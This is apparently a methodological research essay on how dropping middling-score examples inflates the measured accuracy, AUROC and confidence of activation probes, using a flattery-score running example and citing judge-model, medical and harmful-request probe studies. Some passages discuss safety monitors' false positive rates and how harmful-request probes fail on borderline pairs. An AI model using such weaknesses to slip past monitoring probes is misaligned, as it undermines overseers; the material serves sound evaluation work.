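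Strict cutoffs waste much more of the data. With 10,000 scored replies, comparing the top and bottom tenths is only as precise as regression on about 6,200 randomly chosen replies. McKenzie and colleagues drop replies with flattery scores between 30 and 70, and an equivalent filter would lower that figure to about 5,900.

How much a loss of this size matters depends on how many labels the researcher has. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. They found that probe error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, falls towards a floor set by the model's size:

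error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀/(D + D₀)

Here D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number needed to get halfway from chance to the floor. For probes that use the activations of Qwen2.5 models to judge whether statements are true, D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion).

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the fitted constants imply that going from 1,000 labels to 500 lowers the AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.61. Going from 100,000 to 50,000 lowers it only from 0.897 to 0.892, which is much less than the formula's typical error of 0.03. These figures assume that labels are removed at random. Removing the middle half should reduce precision less, so with a large dataset the loss is probably too small to notice. The loss matters more when a researcher has only a few hundred scored examples.

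### When extremes are the cheaper choice

In some activation studies, scoring responses takes less compute than recording their activations. Sun and colleagues used token counts to find their reasoning-length direction, and these take almost no compute once a response exists. If the software that generated the responses didn't save the activations, recording them would require a second pass through the model, and it would make sense to do this only for the longest and shortest responses.

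Storage can also be a problem. One of the two kinds of probe that Wu and Wei tested reads every layer at every token. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a 500-token reply would take up about 131 megabytes at two bytes per number, and 10,000 replies would take up 1.3 terabytes. A researcher without that much space might reasonably keep full activations only for the extremes, although a random sample of the middle would take little extra space.

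Sampling the extremes reduces the work most when a researcher can produce extreme examples directly. Wu and Wei built datasets of up to a million examples from minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement has Bruce Darnell serving in the United States Army and the false one has him in the United States Marine Corps. No one has to score the statements, because each is written to be true or false.

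For a graded concept such as flattery, having a model write extreme examples to order could greatly reduce the number needed. If the model could reliably write replies that score either 20 or 80 in the running example, the standardized scores would be −2 and 2, with a variance of 4. Then 250 such replies would give as precise an estimate of the slope as 1,000 random ones, or about 540 from the outer quarters. This assumes that activations change linearly with the score between 20 and 80, and that replies written to order vary in the same way as replies the model writes without such instructions. Those 250 replies alone can't test the first assumption, but adding a few dozen written to score around 50 would partly test it.

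## Are extreme examples more cleanly labelled?

A judge model is much more likely to put extreme examples on the correct side of the midpoint than middling ones, but it doesn't necessarily score them more accurately. The correct side may be enough for a probe that only has to sort replies into high and low. A concept direction meant to track how strongly a concept is present also needs accurate scores, and dropping the middling examples does little to provide those.

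### The side of the midpoint

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error. For a judge model, a reply's true score is the average score the judge would give it over endless repeats. Suppose the flattery scores in the running example have a reliability of 0.80, meaning that true differences between replies account for 80% of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225. True differences account for 180 of this and errors for the other 45, so the errors have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

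If true scores and errors are both normal, a reply with standardized score s has a true score that averages 0.8s, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a reply above the midpoint, the chance that its true score is below it is

P(wrong side) = Φ(−0.8s / 0.4) = Φ(−2s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A reply that scores 53 has a 34% chance of being on the wrong side, while one that scores 65 has a 2% chance. Averaging over all replies gives the error rate for a median split, which simplifies to arccos(√0.80)/π, or 15%. Averaging over the outer quarters alone gives 2%. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities and cutoffs.

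| Reliability | Median split, all replies | Middle half only | Outer quarters | Outer tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 20% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 27% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 22% | 35% | 9% | 2% |

Extreme groups do have fewer labelling errors, as their defenders usually argue, but most of the errors they remove involve replies near the midpoint. With a reliability of 0.80, the replies that a median split puts on the wrong side have true scores only 3.8 points from the midpoint on average. A regression on the graded scores doesn't split replies into two groups, so it avoids these errors without dropping any replies.

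Human checks of judge models often test only whether the judge can tell which replies are high on a trait and which are low. *Steering at the Source* paired replies scoring above 80 for a trait with replies scoring 10 to 30, and for "passionate" three people agreed with the judge on all ten pairs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used pairs with one score below 20 and one above 70. Agreement on such pairs supports the labels "high" and "low", but it can't show that a reply scoring 80 is more passionate than one scoring 65.

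A filter can also discard examples that people find clear. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used a judge's scores from 0 to 100 only to sort responses into three bins: those showing the requested trait, those in the middle, and those showing its opposite. Four people then labelled 100 of the responses without seeing the scores, and could answer "hard to say". They saw a clear trait or its opposite in 79% of responses. The filter discarded 18% of the responses that people thought expressed the requested trait.

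### The position on the scale

In the calculation above, the judge's errors have the same standard deviation at every score. The outer quarters have fewer wrong labels only because their scores are further from the midpoint.

Preacher and colleagues go further and argue that middle scores are usually more reliable than extreme ones. They give the example of a 15-item questionnaire whose items mostly distinguish between people with average levels of a trait. They used item response theory, which models how the chance of each answer depends on the trait, to calculate the total score's reliability in different parts of the population.

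| Part of the trait distribution | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.01 | 2.88 | 0.81 |
| Middle half | 2.51 | 3.49 | 0.42 |
| Each outer quarter | 1.25 | 2.28 | 0.35 |

When they combined the two outer quarters, the reliability rose to 0.88. A researcher who saw it rise from 0.81 to 0.88 after dropping the middle might conclude that the middle was noisy. But the increase is an artefact. The mean scores in the two quarters are 3.01 and 11.99, and the distance between them counts as true variance once they form one sample. This raises the true variance from 1.25 to about 21.4, although nobody's score has become more precise. (Dividing 21.4 by the sum of 21.4 and the overall error variance of 2.88 gives the published 0.88. Using the error variance of the outer quarters instead would give 0.90.)

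The figures of 0.42 and 0.35 are low for the opposite reason, since each part of the distribution contains little true variance. They are therefore weak evidence that the middle is measured better. Error variance is smaller in the outer quarters, but scores there also change less as the trait changes. The questionnaire's information function is better evidence because it accounts for both effects, and it peaks in the middle. Preacher and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for most questionnaires built this way, but it may not hold for judge models, because a judge's single rating isn't a sum of 15 items.

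Selecting on observed scores, as researchers do in practice, makes reliability even harder to interpret. Preacher and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between true scores and errors in the top quarter of observed scores, because a person with a lower true score needs a larger positive error to get into that group. Two definitions of reliability that normally agree gave values of −0.23 and 1.75 there, although a share of variance must lie between 0 and 1.

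The same artefact affects statistics about judge models. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. In simulations with this same error rate, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu criticizes *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the capability to judge, since reliability also depends on the spread of the samples.

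Selecting responses by score can also inflate agreement between judge and human ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the two on 300 responses, drawn equally from the bottom, middle and top thirds of judge scores. The paper warns that this widened the range of scores and so raised agreement. Even so, the correlations for individual responses ranged from only 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

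### Regression to the mean

Preacher and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people taking the same test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of scores. Of the 500 people who scored in the top or bottom quarter the first time, 382 (76%) scored in the same quarter the second time, and the other 118 moved into the middle half. With a correlation of 0.80, 69% stayed in the same quarter and one person moved to the opposite extreme. Membership of an extreme group is therefore fairly unstable even when almost everyone stays on the same side of the midpoint.

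The cause is regression to the mean. A reply can get into the top quarter because its true score is high, because its scoring error is positive, or both. Rescoring the reply produces a new error, so the second score tends to be closer to the mean. With a reliability of 0.80, replies that scored 80 for flattery would average 74 if the judge scored them again. The average scores of the top and bottom quarters would be 38 points apart at first, but only about 31 points apart after rescoring.

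Dividing the difference in means by the original 38 points therefore underestimates how much activations change per point of true flattery. Keeping the middle examples doesn't fix this, because noise in the scores shrinks an ordinary regression slope by the same factor of 0.80.

Noise can even make the groups look better separated. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) simulated splitting people into two groups at a cutoff on a noisy score. Adding measurement error pushed the groups' average scores further apart, but it also put more people in the wrong group and reduced the standardized difference between the groups on other measures. A noisier judge could therefore produce two sets of replies with more extreme scores but less difference in their activations.

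A second, independent score can separate regression to the mean from real effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. For the fifth of essays with the lowest human scores, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores. For the fifth with the highest human scores, they averaged 216 points below. This pattern could come from judges avoiding both ends of the scale or from errors in the human scores.

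Sunkavalli then took four sets of English essays, each scored by two human raters, grouped the essays by one rater's scores, and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets, but they did not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. The same method would work for flattery. A researcher could score replies twice, select them by the first scores, and use the second to estimate the true difference between the groups.

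### Noise in judge scores

A reliability of 0.80 seems plausible for a judge's agreement with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The reliabilities were only 0.58 and 0.77, but the responses were all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so their true scores varied little. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. This is equivalent to 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives a reliability of 0.80 with the running example's spread of scores. The noise could be larger in the middle of the scale, where scores have more room to move up and down.

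Repeatability also depends on the judge and on what it rates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts. When the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent, their self-agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the models were fairly consistent in rating coherence but very inconsistent in rating fluency. A repeatability figure measured on another trait therefore may not apply to flattery.

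Errors are also unlikely to be normally distributed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) scored 312 outputs three times each. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of outputs, but about one output in twenty had a spread of 10 points or more, and the largest spread was 25. With very strict cutoffs, only a large error can put a reply in the wrong group. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the error rates given above for the outer tenths are too low.

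Running the same judge again removes only part of the noise. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between essays accounted for about 60% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 17%, but don't affect how a single judge ranks essays. Another 15% came from judges ranking particular essays or prompts differently, and 8% from repeated runs. If we treat what the judges have in common as the true score, these components imply a reliability of 0.72 for one judge scoring each essay once. Averaging three runs of the same judge would raise it to 0.77, and more runs could not raise it above 0.80. Averaging one run from each of three different judges would raise it to 0.89.

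*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge, although part of that variation arose because some judges were consistently stricter than others. Using several judges still leaves any bias they share, and that bias can become part of the concept direction.

Small details of the scoring set-up add more variation. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numbers on the rating scale, and with one of the scales, 24% of scores moved by more than 10 points after conversion to a common range. Yamamoto and Kuroki's *PRISM* (2026, not the study of tool-using models with the same name) had a judge rate 16 summaries in one call. Averaging the scores over eight orderings raised their rank correlation with expert ratings from 0.587 to 0.647.

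### Bunching at the ends

Many judges use only a small part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of responses for which GPT-4 had already chosen the better one. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so about 42% were ties. If more than a quarter of replies share the top score, the scores can't determine which of them belong in the top quarter.

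Repeated scores near the limit of a scale can also agree simply because they have little room to differ. Girrbach and colleagues scored each response by the probability that a judge answers "yes" when asked if it is good. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they formed two well-separated groups, but they correlated less well with graded human and GPT-4 ratings than ordinary scores did. A clean separation between two groups of scores is therefore poor evidence that the judge measures degrees of a concept well.

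### Hard to rate or truly intermediate

A flattery score near 50 can be a good label for a moderately flattering reply, or it can be the average of conflicting scores for a reply that has no clear label. If a reply contains one mild compliment, every judge might score it between 45 and 55. If it contains praise that could be sarcastic, one judge might give it 10 and another 90, which also averages 50.

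There is good evidence that ambiguous examples are harder for judges to label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three human annotators. In the studies where people agreed relatively well overall, the models' agreement with one annotator was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed, and 0.66 where they disagreed. But the paper grouped texts by human disagreement rather than by score, so this result doesn't imply that texts with middling scores are ambiguous.

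The evidence that middle examples are labelled less reliably is weaker than it looks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges scored tool use as 0, 0.5 or 1, and 94–97% of the disagreements between judges involved a score of 0.5. But on a three-point scale, the only disagreement that doesn't involve the middle score is between 0 and 1, so judges who made small errors at every level would produce nearly the same pattern.

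To tell ambiguous examples from clear intermediate ones, a researcher needs the spread of several scores as well as their average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluating judges, and reports results separately for items with high, partial and low human consensus. McKenzie and colleagues already had some of this information for their high-stakes dataset, in GPT-4o's confidence ratings. If a model's confidence is a reasonable guide to ambiguity, filtering by confidence without also dropping the middle scores would have removed many of the ambiguous messages and kept the clear intermediate ones. Some of those might still be a third kind of message instead of a midpoint between high and low stakes.

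## How much does leaving out the middle inflate probe accuracy?

In the running example, the same probe is 67% accurate on the full range of flattery scores, 76% accurate when tested only on the top and bottom quarters, and 84% accurate when tested only on the top and bottom tenths. These figures come from the normal model, not real activations, but medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests for decades and have found inflation of roughly this size.

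### Correlations

In the running example, the projection z depends on the standardized score s as

z = ρs + error

Here ρ is 0.5, and the error has a variance of 1 − ρ² at every score. Selecting replies by score changes the variance of s from 1 to k = 1 + xh/p, the factor derived earlier, but it doesn't affect the slope or the error. The covariance of z and s becomes ρk, and the variance of z becomes ρ²k + 1 − ρ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

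r = ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

For the outer quarters, k is 1.86 and the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.62. For the outer tenths, k is 3.25 and the correlation rises to 0.72. The score accounts for 25% of the projection's variance in the full sample, 38% in the outer quarters and 52% in the outer tenths.

Preacher and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 cases each, with true correlations from 0 to 1. The inflation was large for modest correlations and small near either end of the range. They put the peak near 0.5, which matches the formula. Keeping the outer quarters adds 0.12 to a correlation of 0.5, but only about 0.04 to a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9. The running example therefore shows close to the largest absolute inflation, though weak correlations grow the most in relative terms, by up to 36% for the outer quarters.

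The slope stays at 0.5 whichever replies the researcher keeps. For this reason, Preacher and colleagues suggest reporting raw regression weights when a study uses extreme groups. They also warn against comparing inflated effect sizes or combining them in a meta-analysis, although a formula for range restriction can correct an inflated correlation.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Replies with standardized score s have projections z that average 0.5s, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the probe labels replies by the sign of z, it labels a reply correctly with probability Φ(0.58|s|). That probability is 55% for a reply that scores 53, 65% for a score of 60 and 88% for a score of 80. The probe's accuracy on a test set is the average of these probabilities over the replies in the set, so it depends on which replies the researcher kept.

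AUROC behaves similarly, but it compares pairs of replies. The higher-scoring reply in a pair also has the higher projection with probability Φ(0.41 × the gap between their standardized scores). In the earlier example of four replies, the probe would rank reply D (80) above reply A (20) 95% of the time, but reply C (53) above reply B (47) only 56% of the time. Leaving out the middle raises AUROC because it removes all the close pairs, such as B and C.

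The table gives the results for several test sets, with replies labelled "high" if they score above 50.

| Replies in the test set | Correlation | Accuracy | AUROC | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half only | 0.21 | 57% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| All replies | 0.50 | 67% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Outer quarters | 0.62 | 76% | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Outer tenths | 0.72 | 84% | 0.92 | 1.97 |

Here the same direction in the same model has AUROCs of 0.92, which would usually count as good performance for a probe, and 0.73, which would look mediocre.

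Leaving out the middle also makes a probe's false positive rate look too low, which matters for monitors. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags 1% of the replies in the bottom quarter. At this threshold, it catches 18% of the replies in the top quarter. On all the replies, the probe wrongly flags 2.2% of those that score below 50 and catches 13% of those that score above. The false positive rate more than doubles because many of the false positives score between 40 and 50, a range the researcher had left out of the test.

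### Training sets and test sets

Researchers who drop the middle often do so before they split the data, so the filter applies to both training and testing. The two have very different effects on measured accuracy. With a fixed projection, training only has to decide where to put the threshold, and in the running example the symmetry of the scores puts it at zero with or without the middle. The possible combinations are:

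| | Tested on all replies | Tested on the outer quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all replies | 67% (AUROC 0.73) | 76% (AUROC 0.84) |
| Trained on the outer quarters | 67% (AUROC 0.73) | 76% (AUROC 0.84) |

The whole gain comes from filtering the test set. A researcher who filters both the training and test data and retrains the probe would see accuracy rise by nine points, and might conclude that cleaner training data had produced a better probe. But the old and new probes would be equally accurate if both were tested on all the replies.

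Published results often come only from the bottom right cell, as with the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues and the known-entity features of Ferrando and colleagues. These results aren't wrong, but they don't include the full-range figure needed to work out how much the filter contributed.

One simplifying assumption behind the table is that both training sets lead to the same direction. With a limited number of examples, filtering can change how precise the direction is, but any real improvement would also raise accuracy on the full range, shown in the left-hand column.

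The other assumption is that the scores are symmetric. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tests probes on medical questions, puts the boundary of its difference-in-means probe halfway between the average projections of the two classes. Dropping the middle would move this boundary if the scores were skewed. Suppose flattery scores follow an exponential distribution, with many replies near zero and a long upper tail, and that the projection tracks the score perfectly. A probe trained on a median split has its boundary at the average score and correctly classifies 87% of all replies as above or below the median. Training on only the outer quarters moves the boundary to 1.26 times the average score and lowers accuracy on all replies to 78%. The AUROC is 1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

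So filtering the training data can harm a classifier even when the direction is perfect. A researcher can fix this particular problem by choosing the threshold on full-range data.

### Overconfident probabilities

A logistic probe outputs a probability as well as a label, and dropping the middle distorts the probabilities even when scores are symmetric. Dropping examples at random within each class has a much milder effect. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a reply with activation h is high are

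log odds = log(density of h among high replies / density of h among low replies) + log(number of high replies / number of low replies)

If a researcher keeps every high reply and a random tenth of the low ones, neither density changes, but the last term rises by log 10, or about 2.3, for every reply. This shifts the intercept of the logistic regression but does not change the slope, a result that epidemiologists usually credit to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke. Anyone who knows the sampling rates can subtract the shift.

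Medical data support the idea that sampling by class is fairly harmless. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) studied 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. They repeatedly drew samples containing one to four patients without a clot for each patient with a clot. Accuracy estimates for two diagnostic tests were very similar in these samples and in the full group. Doctors had suspected a clot even in the patients who didn't have one, so the samples kept the difficult cases.

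Removing the middle changes the density of each class, because it removes the replies where the two classes overlap most. In the running example, the log odds of a high score at a projection of 1 are about 0.94 across all replies but 1.57 across the outer quarters, so the slope is about two-thirds steeper. The table compares the probabilities from probes trained on the extremes with the actual share of all replies that score above 50.

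| Projection z | Actual share scoring above 50 | Probe trained on the outer quarters | Probe trained on the outer tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 69% | 75% |
| 1 | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 99% |

Across all replies, the probe trained on the outer quarters would have an average confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 67%. On the middle half alone, its average confidence would be 72% and its accuracy only 57%. A probe trained on all the replies would also be overconfident on the middle half, with an average confidence of 65%, because replies with middling scores can't be identified from the projection alone. Leaving the middle half out of training roughly doubles the gap between confidence and accuracy on those replies.

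A researcher who tested the probe on a filtered test set wouldn't notice the problem, because the probabilities are accurate for replies from the outer quarters. Real probes could also be more overconfident than the table suggests. When a training set is perfectly separable, which is more likely with extreme groups and thousands of dimensions, logistic regression without a penalty pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights makes the probabilities less extreme, so the net effect in any given study is hard to predict.

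The closest experiment on language models removed only one end of the range. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They chose 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions that a small Llama model had already answered correctly. The three models they studied got over 90% of these questions right. Probes trained on these questions gave uninformative estimates of uncertainty on much harder ones.

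Hager and colleagues then made copies of each model that were less confident on the easy questions, either by adding random noise to the attention layers or by training the copy to do worse on them. When applied to the original model, probes trained on these copies were notably better calibrated on hard questions and did only slightly worse on easy ones. This is reasonable evidence that a probe needs training examples that span a range of confidence to produce sensible probabilities. It is weaker evidence about extreme groups, because those include both confident successes and confident failures and leave out only the cases in between.

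Poor calibration matters most when a system uses the probe's confidence to decide what to do next. McKenzie and colleagues sent their probe's least confident cases to a larger model for a second assessment. They chose the cases with scores closest to the median probe score, rather than to a probability of 0.5, because the probabilities were imperfectly calibrated. Ranking cases this way avoids the problem as long as the system never needs an actual probability.

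### Evidence from diagnostic tests

A medical test's accuracy can depend on the mix of patients it is tried on, which researchers call the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 article in which Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study with too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease, could misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

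Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation structured much like the running example. Each person has a true value on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a threshold. The test measures the value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. When 20% of the population had the disease and the true values followed a normal distribution, the test detected 85% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 95% of those without it (its specificity). When the values formed two separate humps with few people near the threshold, the same test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

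They also give the hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another tests the general population and reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures, but only 50% by the second's.

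Real studies of medical tests show inflation too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and controls separately tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which this design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one clinical population. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a ratio of 16. Tripling this to 48 would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

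For the probe in the running example, the same ratio is 4 on all replies, 9.9 on the outer quarters and 26.6 on the outer tenths, so these cutoffs multiply it by about 2.5 and 6.6. The threefold figure from medicine falls between them. The comparison is rough because recruiting patients and controls separately changes more than disease severity. Patients from a hospital and controls from elsewhere may also differ in age, other illnesses and how carefully staff examined them.

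The effect isn't universal. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* combined nine studies of a genetic test for tuberculosis, then repeated the analysis without the four that had recruited controls whom no one suspected of having the disease. Overall performance barely changed, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 in the remaining five studies. Easy controls mainly inflate specificity, which was already close to the maximum for this test. The sensitivity estimate was also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92. The nature of the disease may matter too. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity can be independent of the mix of patients if people either have a condition or don't and the test is equally likely to misclassify anyone. A person's sample either contains tuberculosis bacteria or doesn't, whereas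 flattery comes in degrees, so flattery probes are probably closer to the glucose example.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* extends the warning to AI systems that read medical images. Validating these systems on separate groups of patients and controls can inflate their measured performance, because it leaves out conditions that resemble the disease.

### Probes on borderline inputs

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) directly tests how probes trained on a broad contrast perform on more difficult cases. In each of five models, Schwarz built a probe from the difference between the mean activations for 100 clearly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On new requests from similarly broad datasets, the probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999.

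He then applied the same directions and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorized investigation can share most of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama 3.1 8B probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

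Choosing new thresholds on the paired data helped, but the average of the two error rates was still 23–33%. Schwarz also trained other classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the original broad data. These flagged fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

The drop in AUROC is large, but probably only part of it comes from leaving out the middle. The main change is that the legitimate requests in the pairs are more similar to the harmful ones, and topic no longer distinguishes the two. The harmful requests aren't necessarily milder than those in the broad data. Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also lost accuracy, so the problem isn't specific to activations. The probes also rarely flagged the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests chosen to be challenging, so an input that a person would call borderline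 can evidently be easy for a probe.

Schwarz's results also suggest that the choice of training data can matter more than the two-by-two table implies. When he trained probes on labels from the paired requests, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. So the activations contained the information, but the direction from the broad contrast captured it poorly. This can't happen in the running example, because the low, middle and high cases all lie on a single line.

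Koppel and Schler criticized the usual practice of training sentiment classifiers only on clearly positive and clearly negative texts in *The importance of neutral examples for learning sentiment* (2006). They found that such classifiers couldn't accurately identify neutral texts, as the normal model would also predict. More surprisingly, adding neutral examples to the training data made classifiers better at distinguishing positive texts from negative ones. This contradicts the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, where dropping the middle from the training set makes no difference.

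A likely explanation is that neutral texts are not just halfway between positive and negative ones. A classifier trained on film reviews might treat a word as positive only because it happens to be more common in good reviews, and neutral texts that contain the word would correct this. Koppel and Schler worked with text classifiers before language model activations were available, so their result is a reason to test neutral examples in probe training but doesn't show that they will help.

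### The case for a filtered test

Accuracy on a filtered test is still valid for the kind of examples the test includes. In the running example, the probe correctly classifies 76% of replies from the outer quarters. That figure may be more useful than full-range accuracy to a developer who wants to know whether a model represents flattery at all, or who needs an alarm only for blatant cases. Mistaking a reply that scores 51 for one that scores 49 matters little in practice, but it lowers full-range accuracy as much as any other error.

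Tyagi and Heimersheim make a similar argument for their spam filter, and measuring how well a probe works when the model is factually correct is legitimate. But the stricter threshold they plan to try would probably raise the AUROC even if the probes didn't improve, so results from before and after the change would not be comparable.

Labels near the midpoint are unreliable, so full-range accuracy penalizes a probe for errors in the scores. This is another defence of leaving out the middle, but the effect is small in the running example. If the scores have a reliability of 0.80, the correlation of the projection with the true scores is 0.5/√0.80, or 0.56. Judged by the true scores of all replies, the probe's accuracy would be 69% instead of 67%. Label noise explains about two of the nine points that the probe gains on the outer quarters, and most of the rest comes from the test being easier.

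The defence is much stronger if the concept has only two states and middling scores come entirely from noise in the judge. Suppose a reply either contains a compliment or doesn't, and the activations depend only on that. Replies with extreme scores would then have more accurate labels without being any easier for the probe to classify, and accuracy on the outer quarters would be closer to the probe's true accuracy than accuracy on the full range. A researcher would need evidence from the middle of the scale to check this.

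Filtered tests are least useful for comparing probes from different papers. For example, a second probe whose projection has a correlation of 0.6 with the flattery score would be better than the original, whose correlation is 0.5. Their accuracies on all replies would be 70% and 67%. But if one paper tested the second probe on the outer quarters and another tested the original on the outer tenths, they would report accuracies of 81% and 84%, and the original would appear to be better.

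## Does extreme sampling bias the direction itself?

Dropping examples with middling scores doesn't bias the direction if average activations move in a straight line as the score rises. A stricter cutoff makes the difference in means longer, but its direction stays the same. The direction depends on the cutoff when the averages follow a curve and, for some estimators, also when the scatter around the averages varies with the score. These results come from derivations, and very little evidence shows how well their assumptions fit real activations.

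### Straight paths

Let E[h | s] be the average activation of all replies with standardized score s, and suppose that

E[h | s] = μ + γs

Here μ is the average activation of all replies, and γ is the vector by which the average changes when the score rises by one standard deviation (15 points in the running example). Selecting replies by score changes how many replies there are at each score, but not their average activation at that score. Each group's mean is therefore μ plus γ times the group's average score, and subtracting one from the other gives

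w = (average s in the high group − average s in the low group) × γ

The part in brackets is a single number, so w is parallel to γ at every cutoff. This holds even if the scores aren't normal, the groups differ in size or the tails are asymmetric. With normal scores, w is 1.60 times γ for a median split, 2.54 times γ for the top and bottom quarters, and 3.51 times γ for the top and bottom tenths.

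The rate of change doesn't have to be constant either. If activations change quickly between scores of 40 and 60 and hardly at all above 80, γs becomes γg(s) for some function g, and the subtraction still gives a multiple of γ. Random errors in the scores also don't change the angle, because they only mix replies from different points on the same line. However, γ includes everything that changes with the score, such as reply length or a correlated trait, so an unbiased estimate of γ isn't necessarily a pure flattery direction.

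The LDA direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), also depends on the covariance within each group, which does change with the cutoff. Let Ψ be the covariance of activations around the line, and assume it is the same at every score. Replies within a group also differ in their scores, which spreads them out along γ, so

Σ = Ψ + τ²γγᵀ

where τ² is the variance of s within a group. For normal scores, τ² is 0.36 for halves, 0.24 for quarters and 0.17 for tenths. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after an update of this kind, gives

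Σ⁻¹γ = Ψ⁻¹γ / (1 + τ²γᵀΨ⁻¹γ)

The denominator is again a single number, so the cutoff changes the length of the LDA direction but not its angle. In the earlier two-coordinate example, LDA would give a multiple of (1, 0.25) at every cutoff, and the difference in means a multiple of (1, 1).

Logistic regression without a penalty behaves the same way if the scatter around the line is normally distributed and there is enough data. The projection onto Ψ⁻¹γ then contains all the information that helps separate high replies from low ones, and the rest of the activation is independent noise that the best weights ignore. This result can fail with a penalty or a short training run. Im and Li show that when a classifier starts from weights near zero, its first training step goes roughly along the difference in means, and later steps may move away from it. A partly trained or heavily penalized probe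 would probably end up between the difference in means and Ψ⁻¹γ, and its position could depend on how far apart the groups are.

### Vector length

If a researcher uses the difference in means as a steering vector without rescaling it, the cutoff changes the strength of the intervention. Assuming the path is straight, adding the vector once moves an activation by the equivalent of 24 points of flattery for a median split, 38 for the outer quarters and 53 for the outer tenths. Two papers could therefore use the same α and the same direction but differ more than twofold in steering strength.

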